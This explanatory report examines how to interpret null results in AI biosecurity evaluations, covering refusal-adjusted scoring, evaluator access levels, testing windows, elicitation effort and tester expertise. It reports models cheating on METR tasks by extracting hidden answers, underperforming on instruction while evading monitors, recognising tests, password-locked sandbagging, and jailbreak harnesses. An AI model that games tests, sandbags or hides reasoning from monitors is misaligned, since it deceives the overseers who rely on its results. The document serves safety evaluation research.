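In SecureBio's comparison of GPT-5.5 with older models, Anthropic's Opus 4 had a higher corrected score than GPT-5.5 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but it had refused more than 90% of the questions. If a model refuses exactly 90% and gets 70% of the rest right, its corrected score is 70%, but its true score could be anything from 7% to 97%. SecureBio marks such results on its charts, and they are probably not a sound basis for ranking models.

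The scoring method can also determine whether a model reaches a warning score. OpenAI has a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge, which people usually pick up only by doing the work, and its warning score is 80%. Astra's raw score was 63.33% and its adjusted score was 90%. These scores are equivalent to 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals or partial answers, with the 16 counted as right in the adjusted score. Leaving out the 16 would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. To reach 80% on all 60 questions, the model would have needed 10 of the 16. Guessing among four options would have got about 4 of them right, for a total of 70%. The raw score is below the warning score and both corrected scores are above it, but whether the model had the knowledge depends on how it would have answered those 16 questions.

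OpenAI's upper bound, which counts refusals as successes, is most useful when a model still falls below the warning score. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.36% with refusals counted as failures and 45.37% on the upper bound. The warning score was 54%, so refusals cannot explain why Astra fell short. A developer that wants readers to trust a null result should report this bound if the model refused any questions.

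A new model can have a higher upper bound without being more capable, because the adjusted score counts refusals as correct and so rises when the model refuses more often. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in Astra's reported scores to safety training, because Astra refused more on some tests than earlier models had. Comparing adjusted scores with unadjusted ones can also mislead. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that GPT-5.4 looks weak on one chart because its score there is unadjusted. The adjustment had raised that score from 65% to 83.8%.

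None of these methods handles an answer that begins with a refusal and then does the task. On ABLE, SecureBio's correction excludes any run that contains a refusal statement, even if the model went on to earn points, so the corrected score can leave out evidence of capability. Where partial refusals are common, readers would also need the score for the excluded runs.

Other behaviour that spoils a test causes the same problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the cheating runs gave 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400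 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Most leading models produce a working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Testers who see only the answer can't easily tell whether the model tried and failed, disguised a refusal, or deliberately underperformed. The chain of thought sometimes shows which it was.

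Reading a model's reasoning can also show that it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. The model mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, given this awareness and the short testing period. Without the reasoning, those rates would have looked more reassuring than they were. Apollo was not testing biology, but a model that recognises a biological test could hold back in the same way.

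Access to a model's reasoning varies between testers, as does access to helpful-only versions. METR could read the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Apollo could not, so Apollo had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

The reasoning is also becoming less informative. Astra often writes shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and can do more than Sol without writing any. When OpenAI told it to underperform, it seemed able to do so without alerting the monitors meant to catch this. A null result is still stronger evidence when the testers read the reasoning, but the advantage is smaller than it would have been with earlier models.

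### Fine-tuning and access to internals

Testers with permission to fine-tune can train the model further on their own data. This can remove refusals that the developer left in, or bring out skills that prompting didn't. Fine-tuning matters most when the claim covers people who could also fine-tune the model, such as thieves with a copy of it or customers who buy fine-tuning from the developer.

Access to a model's probabilities also reduces the problem of zero successes in n tries. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and some developers let testers see these figures. If a model would pick the right option on a question once in 1,000 attempts, testers who ask it 100 times have about a 90% chance of never seeing the right answer, but with access to the probabilities they would see that it has a small chance of being picked. This works best for short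 answers, since a laboratory plan can be worded in too many ways.

With the deepest access, testers can examine a model's weights and the numbers it computes as it runs. They can look for signs that the model is concealing knowledge or deliberately underperforming, and can alter its internal state to see whether a missing capability appears. On models whose weights are public, these methods have uncovered behaviour that questioning the model had not revealed. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model as of January 2026.

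### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues wanted a shared vocabulary for these arrangements. They treat access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed as three separate things. They define black-box access as being able only to send requests and read outputs, even if the version is helpful-only and its reasoning is visible. Grey-box access adds limited views of the internals and some fine-tuning, and white-box access gives testers full access to the internals.

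Testers can correct errors that access to the model alone would leave if they also have information about the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own test results and the safeguards. For example, testers who can read the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can check whether one of its instructions caused a refusal.

The paper combines these elements into three access levels and matches each to a standard in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it exactly.

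| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, a helpful-only version, visible reasoning and filters that testers can switch off | Minimal: system prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and filter responses | Substantial: adds test methods and run settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
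| AL3 | White-box: adds full internals and custom training methods | Comprehensive: adds full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

The argument for the higher levels is that they reduce false negatives, where testers miss a dangerous capability that the model has. With black-box access, testers can try only a tiny fraction of what someone might ask, so the result depends heavily on which prompts they choose. Each further level gives them ways to detect a capability without finding the right prompt. The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for releases with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 where the decision to release depends on the test.

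Even Access Level 1 (AL1) is better than what some testers of leading models have had, though its name could easily suggest the ordinary arrangement. SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 fell short of it in two ways, since the testers had no helpful-only version and only about a week.

The main argument against deeper access is security. Testers who see output probabilities can use them to work out parts of the model's design, and those with full internals might recover some of its weights. Leaked fine-tuning data or notes on weak points in the filters would help an attacker. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to cause harm, and evaluators who work for several companies could carry trade secrets between them even if they are honest. Staff also have to set up and supervise each arrangement.

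Charnock and colleagues think ordinary precautions can contain most of this risk. The model can stay on the developer's servers, or testers can work on site. Accounts can expire automatically, logs can record what each person did, and contracts can forbid disclosure. They call AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. That seems right for preventing the theft of weights and designs, because other industries protect similar secrets from their auditors. It is less convincing for biology, where the model's answers are themselves hazardous. Keeping the weights on a company server doesn't stop a tester from copying a helpful-only model's answers. Developers may therefore have good reason to give that version to few people, even when they grant other kinds of access freely.

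The paper's levels are inferences from public descriptions of past tests, and companies may dispute its interpretation of the Code. A single level can also hide a weakness, because a test might include fine-tuning but last only three days. The full list of conditions is more useful than the level for judging a null result.

### When safeguards should stay on

If the claim is that a released product won't help someone make a weapon, the right version to test is the product with every safeguard running. Removing the filter or the refusals would introduce an error, because customers never use the model without them.

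SecureBio ran such a test after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of organisations. Its BioTIER benchmark mixes harmless biological requests with ones that a model should refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the harmless requests but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. SecureBio says the best models refuse more than 90%. In the earlier BioTIER run on GPT-5.5, the filter was off for that model but on for GPT-5.4, the model SecureBio compared it with, so a lower refusal rate did not show that the new product would be less safe.

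Testing individual safeguards is still useful to a developer that relies on several. In October 2026 SecureBio received variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one underlying checkpoint but had different safeguards. With the filter off, an early variant rarely refused the DNA-screening task, unlike earlier models tested that way. All the variants with full production safeguards refused it throughout. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that OpenAI then supplied an updated variant in which the model itself refused every request on the task. Testers with only the complete product would have seen refusals every time and missed that the model was relying on its filter.

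Developers use capability thresholds to decide whether a model needs strong safeguards, so they can't assume those safeguards when they measure the capability. A null result from the protected product is therefore weak evidence for a verdict such as "below Critical", however well the product refuses. But a high score from a helpful-only version doesn't show that customers can get the same help. SecureBio asks developers for both snapshots as close to deployment as possible and snapshots without filters or safety training. It also undertakes to disclose which configuration it used for each evaluation. Readers need that detail to match a result to the claim it is meant to support.

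### One week or four

The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Published access periods have often been much shorter.

| Test | Window | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | About one week | About 5 |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | 2 to 9 April 2026 | 6 |
| Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra (deception) | Three days | 3 |
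| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | 26 October to 13 November 2026, from first access to final report | 15 |

The figures for Claude come from Charnock and colleagues, who also report that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. The count of working days for SecureBio includes every weekday and doesn't subtract public holidays.

The GPT-6.2 window is the longest in the table, but the versions available to SecureBio changed partway through. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, after five working days. It received updated launch-candidate configurations on 6 November and delivered the final report a week later, so it had about six working days to test them, the same as for GPT-5.5. The public release followed on 17 November.

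In a week, testers can run the benchmarks they already have and try familiar prompts. Charnock and colleagues think that testers with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, build suitable software around it or repeat failed runs. Relying on existing tests may be adequate for a standard set of virology questions, but it is a more serious limit on null results about novel weapons, for which the established tests are few and new.

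Extra days also mean extra hours if the number of testers stays the same. SecureBio's three experts spent 22 hours in conversation with GPT-5.5 over six working days. At the same pace, 20 working days would have allowed about 73 hours. Under the constant-rate model of a search, the longer test would raise the probability of detection from 36% to 77% if a find takes 50 hours on average, but only from 10% to 31% if it takes 200 hours. If trained refusals would have blocked the find altogether, the 14 extra working days would have made no difference.

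A longer testing window before release can make results less accurate, because testers may have to start with an older checkpoint. To give SecureBio 20 working days before the GPT-5.5 card came out on 23 April, OpenAI would have had to open access by 26 March, when the model may have been further from its final form. This is a better explanation for the late start of SecureBio's access than for its early end. If access had continued from 2 April until the day before publication, SecureBio would have had 15 working days instead of six, and could have checked newer checkpoints as they appeared. OpenAI would still have needed time to read the findings and act on them, which is a good reason to ask for preliminary results early, as happened with GPT-6.2.

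Better access can partly make up for a short testing period. With output probabilities, testers can get more precise results from fewer runs, and a developer's own test results can show them where to look. But testers need time to use what they receive, and three days is too short to make much use of a long set of internal reports. Charnock and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of access can't fully replace one another.

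If a developer withdraws the tested checkpoint when the testing period ends, nobody outside the company can repeat the test or try a better method on the same model. Customers can still use the released product, but its safeguards are on, and they usually can't get access to the helpful-only version.

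## How hard did the testers try?

In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as its earlier model o1. OpenAI had used an easier format of the test, in which the model picks one right answer from a list. SecureBio later ran both models in the format it recommends, where the model must pick all the true statements and no false ones. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that OpenAI's results had not shown.

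In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling and could no longer separate the two models. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, which may have contributed. Either way, the published scores did not show a nine-point gain, and counting the testers' hours would not have revealed it.

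Access limits what testers can do with a model, but within those limits they make many choices like this one. To judge how hard they tried, a reader needs to know what they did as well as how long it took.

### Six parts of the effort

Elicitation effort has at least six parts, and testers can report each of them separately.

| Part | Useful facts for a reader |
|---|---|
| Staff time | Hours per person, split between preparation, questioning and grading |
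| Prompting | Number of distinct approaches, and whether testers adapted them to this model |
| Harness and tools | Name of the harness, and which software, data and web access it offered |
| Budget per attempt | Reasoning setting, and limits on text, steps and time |
| Number of attempts | Tries per task, and whether the score is the average or the best |
| Fine-tuning | Purpose, data, amount of training, and whether scores were still rising at the end |

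These parts can't be converted into a common unit. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had used over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks that would defeat GPT-5.6's safeguards. SecureBio's experts spent 22 hours in conversation with GPT-5.5. An automated search can try a vast number of variations, while an expert may recognize unusual knowledge in a single reply. Readers can't learn much from either total unless they know what an hour of that work typically achieves.

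Even staff hours are hard to compare. A team that reuses a well-developed set of tests may spend only a few hours on a new model but benefit from years of earlier work. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, listed how to measure human effort in evaluations as an open research question.

### When the harness matters

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on questions about biological knowledge barely changed with the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps during a test. SecureBio reported that the model scored 68% on World-Class Biology with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as the harness, and about 68% without it. Without Codex, the model scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 60% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. The best scores for any configuration in OpenAI's system card round to the same numbers,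 so Codex apparently didn't raise those scores either.

This is roughly what one would expect, because a model that has learned the answer to a question can give it without any tools. On longer tasks, the model has to keep track of earlier results, run software and recover from mistakes, so a weak harness can make it fail at something it could otherwise do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 does better in cybersecurity tests on simulated computer networks when the harness condenses earlier work and keeps the relevant parts available to the model. A tester whose harness lacked that feature would underestimate the model.

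Biological tests that involve software have the same weakness. In April 2026 SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 and other models tasks such as designing DNA fragments and writing code for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 reasoned well about the biology but sometimes made simple errors with the tools, such as submitting a script with the wrong indentation. A harness that checked each script before submission might have prevented some of those failures and raised the score without changing what the model knew about biology.

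SecureBio ran all the models on these tasks in the same harness, which is the right choice for comparing them. OpenAI also recommends a shared set-up for comparisons, but it recommends the strongest credible set-up for claims about what a model can do at its best, and a null result is a claim of that kind. A standard harness can treat every model fairly and still lead testers to underestimate all of them. Readers should therefore be wary of a "below the threshold" verdict that rests on a test designed to rank models.

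OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, and advises them on how to get the best performance. METR received a guide to setting up Codex for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. Such advice should help testers who have only a few days with a model, because the developer has usually had months to learn what works. But testers who rely on it may also share the developer's blind spots. SecureBio says it received OpenAI's suggestions for GPT-5.6 Sol but kept control of its own methods, which seems the best arrangement.

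Attackers can build harnesses too. The UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI supplied for testing GPT-5.5. Its testers then strengthened the attack by using Codex to build a custom harness around the jailbreak. A test designed around attackers typing requests into a chat window by hand may miss this kind of misuse.

### Larger budgets and more attempts

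Models that reason before answering, or work in many steps, often do better when testers let them produce more text. Testers usually measure this text budget in tokens, short pieces of text. In one of the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, according to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI advises evaluators to describe such a score as performance under a given budget, not as the limit of what the model can do.

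*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines how common this problem is by comparing the budget at which scores level off on each benchmark with the budget that published tests typically use. If scores level off only above the typical budget, a model may have failed because it ran out of budget. According to the study, low-budget tests may miss some capabilities, and may miss more as models advance. A budget that was large enough for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's.

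However, more spending does not always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares two kinds of security test. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, success rose with the budget, though unevenly. On a defensive test, in which models investigate security records, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and cost less than its rivals. GPT-5.5 cost almost twice as much and made more than twice as many tool calls, but scored lower. A developer that reports a very large budget has not necessarily run a strong test.

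Testers can also use their budget for repeated attempts, but how much this helps depends on whether anyone can recognise a success. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. In 12 independent attempts, it has about a 99% chance of giving the right answer at least once. But someone who can't tell which answer is right and picks the most common one will usually be wrong, and more attempts make that mistake more likely.

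Success is easy to check in many hacking challenges because the model has to recover a hidden piece of text. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's model gpt-oss on professional-level challenges of this kind. They estimated that it would solve 75% of them with 367 attempts at each. On one set of multiple-choice biology questions, they had several copies of the model answer independently and took the most common answer, but this did not raise the score.

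The striking results on token budgets mostly come from cybersecurity, so they may exaggerate how much a larger budget would reveal in biology. They are a better guide to biological tasks that a computer can score, such as some kinds of protein design. Someone would have to test each version of a laboratory plan, which takes far longer than generating another version.

Evaluators also repeat tests to get a reliable average. SecureBio ran its knowledge tests on GPT-5.5 at least ten times and reported the mean. This makes the score more precise, but it doesn't measure what a patient user could get by choosing the best of ten answers. A statement that testers "ran each task ten times" could mean that they averaged the results or that they kept the best one.

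### What "we fine-tuned the model" leaves open

OpenAI did the work on gpt-oss because it planned to publish the model's weights. Anyone could then train the model further, so a test of the original version would have shown little about the risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports its Safety Advisory Group's conclusion that the larger model did not reach the High threshold in biology, even after "robust fine-tuning" with the company's own training system.

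Wallace and colleagues first fine-tuned gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals nearly to zero without damaging the model's general abilities. They also trained it to search the web and answer biological questions. The training data included public and private question sets, as well as laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find.

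The results varied widely between tests. On long-form questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused. The fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%, but it fell short of the experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built a dataset for that skill. Overall it scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be under the High threshold. On SecureBio's four external tests, it was roughly level with o3.

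This account is unusually full, and it shows how much is missing from the phrase "we fine-tuned the model", starting with the purpose of the training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the model's improvement in biology to the end of refusals and the use of a web browser, so much of the gain was closer to what testers get from a helpful-only version with internet access. A reader who knew only that OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss might think the training had added a lot of biological skill.

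Wallace and colleagues also call their dataset relatively small, with gaps in the skills it covered, because experts have to select good examples in specialised fields. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the text it first trained gpt-oss on, and the team acknowledges that restoring it might raise the scores further. But they found that o4-mini, whose training data did not have the same reduction in biological text, performed about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests. This suggests that the missing material made little difference, although these are two different models.

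The amount of training is harder to establish. The study simulates an attacker with a large computing budget, such as several million dollars' worth of GPU time, which may differ from what OpenAI spent. Wallace and colleagues also plot scores against training steps, so readers can check whether progress had slowed, but they can't work out from the number of steps alone how much computing or how many examples the training used. The team shares only high-level details because a full recipe could help someone repeat the training to cause harm.

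A null result after fine-tuning is strongest if the scores had levelled off. If they were still climbing when training stopped, more training might have pushed the model past the threshold. Levelling off is weaker evidence when the data are poor, because the model may only have learned all it could from those examples. Wallace and colleagues say they may not have reached the model's maximum, and name limited data and a simple harness among the possible reasons.

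OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss added little to the risk because other open models already scored at or near its level on most biology tests. OpenAI did not fine-tune those models, so their scores are probably underestimates too. That mostly strengthens its argument about added risk, but it also means the study doesn't establish how dangerous the best open models already were.

### Models with a known hidden skill

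Testers can rarely tell from a real test what they missed. Researchers can instead take a model with a known skill, make it hide that skill, and measure which methods bring it back. These models are positive controls for elicitation methods.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest between two teams from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, of which two had learned to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as switching languages. The second team, of three or four people, had to work out which models were deliberately underperforming.

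The investigators first spent 160 person-hours examining the models, which they were not allowed to train. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. They were then given another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune. They found the underperformer they had missed, but still classified only two models correctly.

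That total makes fine-tuning look less useful than it was. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both underperforming models to full performance. The investigators still struggled because the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This is a smaller problem in a test of dangerous capability, because the testers mainly need the skill to appear, whatever had suppressed it.

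By that standard, one training example achieved more than 160 hours of other methods did. The total effort was also greater than 160 hours, because the count began when the investigators received the models, and they had prepared most of their methods before then.

But the example had to come from the task on which the model was underperforming. Training on other tasks or training the model to stop refusing did not restore the hidden skill. A helpful-only version that answers every question could therefore still give worse answers than it is capable of. Testers can take correct examples for virology questions from the answer key, but there is no key for the design of a novel weapon, and writing one would be dangerous. The investigators in this study took their examples from a stronger model, which a developer testing the strongest model there is cannot do.

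Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of methods in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They instructed four models to give wrong answers and then tried to recover the right ones. One of their tests was WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

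| Model | Told to underperform | Better of two prompting methods | Fine-tuned on four examples | Selected internals adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.8% | 28.3% | 58.6% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.5% | 22.4% | 57.9% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.3% | 63.8% | 54.8% | 63.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.8% | 48.3% | 57.3% | 57.5% |

The last column shows results for the team's own method, which retrains a few internal components of the model. The fine-tuning result for Llama comes from a lighter technique that trains a small set of added parameters.

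Prompting alone would have revealed Qwen's hidden knowledge but almost none of Mistral's. WMDP questions have four options, so a tester who saw Mistral score 28% after careful prompting would reasonably have concluded that it was guessing. Fine-tuning on four examples showed that it could answer more than half of the questions. If a team reports only that it "tried several prompting strategies", a reader can't know whether the model was more like Qwen or Mistral.

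Fine-tuning does not always work better than prompting. Niyigaba and colleagues also tested models trained to answer correctly only when given a password. On one of these, a version of Mistral, both prompting methods recovered scores of 50% or more, while full fine-tuning averaged 18%. A team that tries one kind of method thoroughly may therefore do worse than a team that tries several kinds quickly.

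The choice of training examples had a different effect here than in the earlier contest. The four examples came from a general-knowledge test, yet they also restored performance on hazardous questions, probably because these models were following one instruction to fail at everything, whereas the contest's models had learned to fail at particular tasks. Testers don't know in advance which kind of model they have, so they should report how closely their training examples matched the test.

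Both studies are limited guides to real models. The researchers created the underperformance on purpose, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-trained models may be easier to unlock than a model that holds back because of goals it has developed. The tests also had clear right answers, so it is still unknown how well any of these methods would bring out a hidden ability to plan original research.

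### Performance against effort

Niyigaba and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with more examples, five times at each size. The average scores on the hazardous-knowledge test, with the standard deviation between runs, were:

| Training examples | Qwen3-32B | Mistral-24B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.8% ± 14.5 | 58.6% ± 7.5 |
| 8 | 59.5% ± 6.0 | 59.1% ± 2.6 |
| 16 | 64.1% ± 0.9 | 60.3% ± 4.1 |

With only four examples, the result depends heavily on luck. A single run on Qwen could easily have ended near 40%, and a tester who stopped there would have missed much of the model's knowledge. With 16 examples, the Qwen runs give almost the same result.

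Qwen's average rose between four and five points each time the number of examples doubled, with no clear sign of slowing, while Mistral's rose less than two points in total. "We fine-tuned on 16 examples" describes the same effort for both models, but a reader who saw the curves would suspect that Qwen could score higher with more examples.

A curve of performance against effort is therefore more informative than a total, because it shows how fast the score was rising when the testers stopped and how far it was from the warning score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on OpenAI's open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, 10.5 points below the warning score of 54%. If each doubling of some kind of effort added 3.5 points, three doublings would close the gap. That is eight times the effort, which is within reach of many attackers. If each doubling added half a point, closing the gap would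 take 21 doublings, or about two million times the effort. Both rates are invented to show that the same score can support very different conclusions.

Developers have begun to publish such curves. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI plots many scores against reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, instead of giving a single number. Reasoning effort is only one part of the table of effort, and a curve that is flat for it might still rise steeply with better tools or fine-tuning. A null result would therefore be more convincing with a separate curve for each part that testers could vary. In its call for proposals, Open Philanthropy also asked how performance improves with more work on prompting, harnesses and fine-tuning, and how this differs between models.

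Producing a curve can be expensive, because each point requires another test. For curves that show scores at different budgets, testers can avoid the extra tests by using the method in *Beyond Success Rate*. They take completed runs and work out what the score would have been if they had stopped each one earlier, so one expensive set of runs yields a whole curve. The result is approximate, because a model told it had a smaller budget might have worked differently.

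Expert red-teamers could do something similar by noting the time of each new finding, rating its seriousness, and publishing the running total without describing any findings. If SecureBio's experts had made most of their discoveries in the first 10 of their 22 hours, more time with the same methods would probably have added little. If they were still finding things at a steady rate in the last hour, the test ended too early.

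The more serious objection is that a flat curve can be misleading. In the contest Taylor and colleagues ran, a plot of the hidden model's score might well have looked flat through all 160 hours of prompting, and then one training example would have raised it to full performance. A curve can show that one method has stopped producing gains, but not that a different method would fail too. Readers therefore need the list of methods along with the curves, and a null result deserves more weight when several unrelated methods levelled off at about the same score.

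### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises it is being tested may refuse more often, take more care, or deliberately do worse.

Recent tests, including Apollo Research's work with GPT-6 Astra, have found that models often recognize that they are being tested. Apollo had earlier given GPT-5.5 a test in which the model understood that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. OpenAI reported that the model still scored 99.6% to 100%, so it showed little sign of holding back. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the counterfactual versions.

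These figures do not show that either model hid a biological capability. GPT-5.5's high scores are direct evidence that it did not underperform on those questions. They are weaker evidence about other tests, because a model that recognises a test of honesty might behave well only on that test. Biological tests may also be easy to recognise, since few ordinary users ask a long series of expert questions about dangerous viruses.

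Testers can check whether recognising a test affected a model's score. If they can read the model's reasoning, they can compare its scores on samples where it mentioned being tested with its scores on the rest. Similar scores would suggest that recognition made little difference, although the model may have recognised a test without mentioning it. Testers can also rewrite the tasks to look more like ordinary use and see whether the score changes.

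Fine-tuning offers a check that does not depend on reading the model's reasoning. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on correct examples of the test task to remove any deliberate underperformance before measuring capability. If the score barely changes after the training, recognition is a less likely explanation for a low result. If it rises sharply, the first score was too low, though the check may not show why.

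## Who were the testers?

Anyone who tests a model for dangerous biological skills needs to know both biology and how to get good work out of a language model. The phrase "expert red-teamer" covers both, but the credentials that developers and evaluators publish are mostly evidence of expertise in biology.

### Biology and skill with models

Testers need to know biology to choose revealing questions and to tell a good answer from a fluent bad one. When SecureBio's three PhDs questioned GPT-5.5, the model occasionally drew conclusions that the paper it cited did not support. It repeated them under further questioning until someone pointed out the error. A tester who didn't know the paper could have recorded the answer as strong.

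Testers without specialist training can also get answers they can't assess. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that some crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) devised attacks whose results only a specialist could judge, and that the researchers weren't sure the crowdworkers knew enough to judge them.

Biological expertise includes practical skill as well as book knowledge. Someone may know in theory how to keep cells alive in a dish and still not notice when a culture is failing. Testers who have never done lab work may not notice when a model's plan leaves out a step that people usually learn in the lab.

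Skill with models includes breaking a task into parts, supplying the right context, and noticing when a refusal still contains the answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that people without this skill can get much less out of models. They gave biology novices several leading models of 2025 and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. On SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models working alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the scores were 61% and 42%. The pattern reversed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

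On many tests, the novices would have done better if they had copied the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues found that greater deference to the models was associated with higher scores, so the novices probably lost some points by overruling correct answers. Those mistakes reflect a weakness in biology as much as in prompting, and the study can't separate the two.

People can learn some of the skill of prompting models quickly. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 lay participants had 45 minutes to get a model to produce stereotypes about their own identities. They struggled at first but improved markedly after their first success. This suggests that teaching a virologist to prompt is easier than teaching a prompting specialist virology. But stereotypes are easy to recognise, so these participants knew at once when an approach had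 worked, whereas a biologist probing a model for help with an unfamiliar experiment would not.

### What degrees, years and employers show

A doctorate in a relevant field doesn't show bench experience, since a computational biologist may never have grown a virus. Years of hands-on work are better evidence of practical skill, provided they are recent and in the right specialty.

Experts can't always judge an answer, even in their own specialism. The virologists who averaged 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test could use the internet and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, according to Zhang and colleagues. The scoring is strict, so they knew more than the figure suggests, but a tester with a doctorate in virology will still often meet virology answers that they can't confidently mark right or wrong.

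If a report names the testers' employer, readers can look up the organisation's earlier work. Working in a university virology department is evidence of biological skill, and working for an organisation that regularly tests models is some evidence of skill with models. However, individual testers may not have the skills their employer is known for.

There is only indirect evidence that SecureBio's three testers were skilled at working with models. SecureBio compares GPT-5.5 with its findings from earlier manual tests, including tests of OpenAI's o3, so the organisation had evidently done such testing before, though perhaps not with the same three people.

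The word "expert" may not refer to formal training. In a footnote to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI explained that it based the term on a range of domain knowledge and lived experience. That was sensible for an exercise that covered many kinds of harm, but it could have misled readers who pictured a panel of scientists.

### Reading success and failure

How much the testers' skill matters depends on what they found. If unskilled testers get dangerous help from a model, more skilled testers probably could too, and so could many attackers. If they get nothing, someone more skilled might still succeed. Success by skilled testers shows only that people with similar skill can get that help, but if they fail, less skilled people would probably fail as well.

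The reader who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the model has the dangerous capability would lower that estimate to 26% if a weak tester, who would find the capability 20% of the time if it existed, found nothing. If a strong tester, who would find it 80% of the time, found nothing, the estimate would fall to 8%. Leaving false alarms aside, a success by either tester would show that the model has the capability, but the weak tester's success would also show how little skill is needed to use it.

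A null result is therefore more convincing when the testers had strong credentials, and vague credentials are a reason to doubt it. Strong credentials behind an alarming result are mildly reassuring. In both cases, the testers need to be skilled in both biology and using AI models. A less eminent virologist who uses models every day might find something that an eminent one who has hardly used a chatbot missed.

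### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, began an experiment to see whether a few capable physicists could design a credible atomic bomb from unclassified sources. The "Nth country" in the experiment's name was whichever country might next try to build a bomb. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) gives short biographies of the three participants. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started in 1964, and Robert Selden joined in March 1965. All three received doctorates in physics in 1964, but none had worked on weapons. Their theses were on radioactive decay, iron under high pressure, and liquid helium.

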